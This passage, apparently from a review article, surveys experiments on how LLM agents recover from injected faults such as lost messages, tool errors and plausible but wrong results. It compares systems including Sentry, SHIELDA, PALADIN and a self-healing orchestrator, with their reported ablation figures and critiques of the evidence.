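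Warnings and reminders have had mixed results in other experiments. In ToolMaze, telling agents that tools may fail helped many of them stop when they reached a dead end. In Kraishan's experiment, reminding Claude models to check every result did not change how often they noticed wrong values.

Instructions about faults can also do harm when there is no fault. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined ACE, which collects lessons from earlier tasks and keeps them in the agent's prompt. One such lesson might be to broaden a search that keeps finding nothing. With such lessons in its prompt, an agent in WebShop, the simulated store also used in Camel, found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

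Removing the lessons about failures raised ACE's average reward in WebShop from 0.335 to 0.391, where the maximum is 1. In Mind2Web Replay, a test built from recorded web tasks, the average share of steps completed rose from 56.2% to 64.3%. The agent has to judge at every step whether a lesson applies, and a small model like the one in this test (Qwen3.5-9B) often judges wrongly. A stronger model might do better.

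### Reasoning

The 100% activation rate for reasoning has a similar problem. Jia and colleagues use a cross to mark a tier that activated but didn't resolve the fault. An agent that "fully accepts and executes misinformation" gets a cross, not an empty cell, so reasoning can count as activated even when the agent completely fails to notice a false statement. This makes some sense, because a model is reasoning whenever it produces an action, but it means the rate doesn't show how often agents detect faults.

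Reasoning is also the hardest source of recovery to remove, since an agent needs its model to function. Kaynar and colleagues removed only the written reasoning, which increased fabrication but left the share of correct answers about the same. Another option is to change the model, which recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures in *When Messages Go Wrong*, while changing to the flat arrangement recovered between 19.3% and 27.0%.

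This comparison favours structure, because many of the faults removed information that no model could have deduced. If the worker's message with the March total never arrives, a better model still won't know the total. It may be better at noticing the gap and asking again, but the sequential workflow gave agents little opportunity to do that. Reasoning should matter more for contradictory instructions or an impossible plan, because the relevant information is already in the prompt.

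### Outside information

Rereading a web page, asking the user and querying a database again all bring in facts that the agent didn't have or had lost, and recovery can depend on them. In 110 DeepSeek runs on the website-administration tasks in *When Messages Go Wrong*, the injector removed a tool result while the agent was still browsing. The agent later received another table from the site in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the injector instead removed the evidence after browsing had finished, no agent made another tool call and no run succeeded.

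Runs with a later table may have been easier in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the table made the difference. A second test is stronger. The researchers added a check that rejected altered evidence and requested it again, then varied how far the fault reached. Each entry in the table covers 18 runs:

| What the fault altered | Sequential, no protection | Sequential, protected | Flat, no protection | Flat, protected |
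|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first delivery of the evidence | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The first delivery and the redeliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check worked equally well in every row, but detecting bad evidence does not help if the replacement is also bad. Rereading the page is therefore better than getting another copy of the worker's message, which may repeat the error. On a set of forum tasks with altered evidence, checking and rereading raised success from 33.3% to 77.8%, the same rate as without a fault. Rereading only after a failed check used two fewer web requests per fault-free run than always rereading, a reduction of 15.4% in the sequential arrangement.

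### Programs that choose a repair

Many recoveries combine several sources, so some researchers have built programs that diagnose a fault and choose the response. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 types of exception in 12 parts of an agent system, such as its goal, memory and tools. They also defined 48 handling patterns, each with three components:

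- Local handling deals with the failed operation, for example by retrying it, rephrasing a prompt or switching tools.
- Flow control determines whether the agent continues, skips the step or aborts.
- State recovery rolls back or compensates for changes, or does nothing if there is nothing to undo.

For a locked database, SHIELDA's pattern might be to retry after a pause, continue, and leave the state unchanged. If the retries fail, SHIELDA looks for an earlier cause or passes the problem to a person or another agent.

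Zhou and colleagues tested this on one case. They asked AutoPR, an agent that proposes code changes on GitHub, to add a reviewer to a proposed change. AutoPR planned to edit a file that controls GitHub's automation. GitHub rejected the edit because the agent lacked permission, so retrying couldn't help. The researchers traced the file named in the error back to the plan and gave AutoPR a new prompt that forbade editing that folder. AutoPR then made a plan that GitHub accepted.

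This is weak evidence that SHIELDA works. Zhou and colleagues simulated its logging component by analysing the logs by hand, and they report no success rate or cost. Their new prompt also suggested a solution, which was to mention the reviewer in the text. AutoPR did roughly that, which isn't the same as adding a reviewer.

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, provide more numbers. Their program classifies a fault, chooses a repair within a fixed budget and verifies the result. For instance, it retries after a timeout but fetches new data when the old data is stale. They compared it with simpler methods on 100 simulated tasks:

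| Method | Tasks completed | Calls per task | Tasks completed with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 1.61 | |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 2.24 | 85.3% |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 3.63 | 88.2% |
| Diagnose and choose a repair | 98.8% | 3.25 | 94.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test with more frequent faults. With five attempts, all three recovery methods completed over 99% of tasks, so diagnosis mainly helps when there are few attempts.

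Removing the classifier lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7% in a test with faults at every setting. Removing the targeted repairs gave the same figures. These results aren't independent, because the program can't choose a suitable repair without a diagnosis. Removing the verifier made no difference on faults with a clear signal and saved one call per task. When tool results were plausible but wrong, however, the program returned an undetected wrong answer in 17.6% of cases without the verifier and in none with it.

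In their main tests, Babu and Agrawal simulated the agent's behaviour instead of running a language model, and their program had a prepared repair for each kind of fault they injected. The results therefore show how much accurate diagnosis could help, but not how accurately a program can diagnose faults in real use. When a live model used the tools, all three recovery methods completed all 30 of their runs, so that test couldn't show whether one method was better than another. Removing the verifier from the live version reduced success from 100% to 96.7%, a difference of one run in 30.

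### Learning from repaired failures

Sentry, Ji and colleagues' program, works with a live model and failures that arise on their own. When an action is invalid, Sentry returns it to the agent along with the required format. For loops, stalled progress and unsupported reasoning, it diagnoses the problem and gives the agent up to five lessons from similar failures. It then monitors the agent's next ten steps and stores a new lesson if the problem seems resolved. The lessons stay outside the agent's prompt until a matching failure occurs.

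Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn. AppWorld is a test with simulated everyday apps, and both the agent and Sentry used Qwen3.5-9B:

| Version | WebShop reward | AppWorld checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without Sentry | 0.170 | 25.6% |
| Complete Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% |
| Without repair of invalid actions | 0.297 | 31.2% |
| Without advice on other failures | 0.272 | 26.9% |
| Without learning new lessons | 0.295 | 28.9% |
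| Without verifying recoveries before storing lessons | 0.343 | 33.5% |
| Without checking whether help is needed | 0.136 | 23.7% |

In WebShop, removing the repair of invalid actions lowers the score by 0.171, and removing the advice lowers it by 0.196. These drops add up to 0.367, more than the 0.298 that Sentry adds in total, so the two components evidently depend on each other. In the last row, the agent received help whether or not it needed it, and did worse than with no help.

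They also copied 200 runs at the point where Sentry was about to give advice, and continued each one with and without the advice. Agents recovered from the immediate problem in 33.5% of the runs without advice and 60.5% of those with it. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25. The final scores are stronger evidence than the recovery rates, because Sentry's own verifier judged the recoveries and human annotators agreed with such judgments only 81.8% of the time.

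Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone across four benchmarks. It added 46 seconds per task in Mind2Web Replay but saved 32 seconds in software repair and 46 in AppWorld, probably because agents spent less time in loops. Stored lessons carried over to new tasks. With lessons from 50 WebShop tasks and no further learning, the average reward on 50 other tasks was 0.364, compared with 0.251 without the lessons. Placing all the lessons in the agent's prompt as well reduced the average reward to 0.296.

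### Training a model to recover

Another approach is to change the model itself. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, took recorded runs of agents using tools, cut them off at the first failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery. This produced over 50,000 training examples. The training minimises

*L* = *L*ₛ + λ*L*ᵣ

where *L*ₛ measures how badly the model predicts the text of successful runs, *L*ᵣ measures the same thing only for text that follows a "Recovery:" tag, and λ sets how much extra weight the recoveries get. During a run, PALADIN also searches a bank of more than 55 known failures for the closest match and applies the stored response. For a denied permission, for example, that response is to stop and report the problem.

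According to the paper's abstract, recovery rose from 23.75% to 89.86% of failures (the results table has 89.68%). This compares an untrained model without the bank to a trained model with it. Results from elsewhere in the paper help to separate the two. The critic in the third column is an untrained agent that could look up prepared recovery actions, with access to them 70% of the time:

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with critic and prepared actions | Trained, no bank | Trained, with bank |
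|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training alone helped a lot, but an untrained agent with a list of prepared actions did better for all four models. Much of PALADIN's success therefore seems to come from the bank, which is outside information with a fixed rule for retrieving it. Testing the complete bank without training would show how much training adds, but Vuddanti and colleagues don't report such a test.

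It is also unclear whether the training carries over to unfamiliar faults. The paper describes a test with errors missing from the bank, but the recovery rates match those of the main test to one decimal place for all four models, so both sets of figures probably come from a single test. On a separate set of tasks from another benchmark, the trained models recovered from 73% to 93% of failures, which suggests that the method works with other tools. But GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce recoveries that GPT-5 rates highly. A cleaner test would leave one class of error out of both the training data and the bank, then inject it into real tools.

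### What experiments have isolated

In the table below, "removal" means an experiment compared agents with and without the part of the source of recovery named in the cell. "Observed" means researchers saw the source at work or compared different systems, without isolating it. "Untested" means the experiments did neither. A "removal" entry doesn't imply that the part helped. The reminder to check results and the saved conversation log, for example, brought no measurable gain. Training counts as a change to reasoning, but PALADIN's results cover mixed tool errors and don't show the effect for any single row.

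| Fault | Structure | Rules | Prompts | Reasoning | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that can't be carried out | Observed | Observed | Removal: warning that tools may fail | Observed | Observed |
| Missing or vague information | Observed | Untested | Observed | Observed | Removal: chance to ask the user |
| False or contradictory information | Removal: inspector that reviews messages | Untested | Observed | Observed | Observed |
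| Lost memory or overlong context | Removal: separate list of instructions | Observed | Removal: repeating the instruction | Observed | Removal: saved conversation log |
| Malformed tool call | Observed | Removal: format check with a request to correct | Removal: note explaining the error | Observed | Observed |
| Tool that returns an error | Observed | Removal: automatic retries | Removal: note recommending a response | Removal: written reasoning | Observed |
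| Tool result that looks right but is wrong | Removal: monitor that checks the answer | Removal: consistency check | Removal: reminder to check results | Removal: written reasoning | Removal: cue to reread the record |
| Action with an unknown outcome | Removal: ledger of actions | Removal: request numbers | Observed | Observed | Removal: status query after a crash |
| Lost, altered or repeated message | Removal: direct line between agents | Removal: resending and suppressing duplicates | Untested | Observed | Removal: requesting the evidence again |
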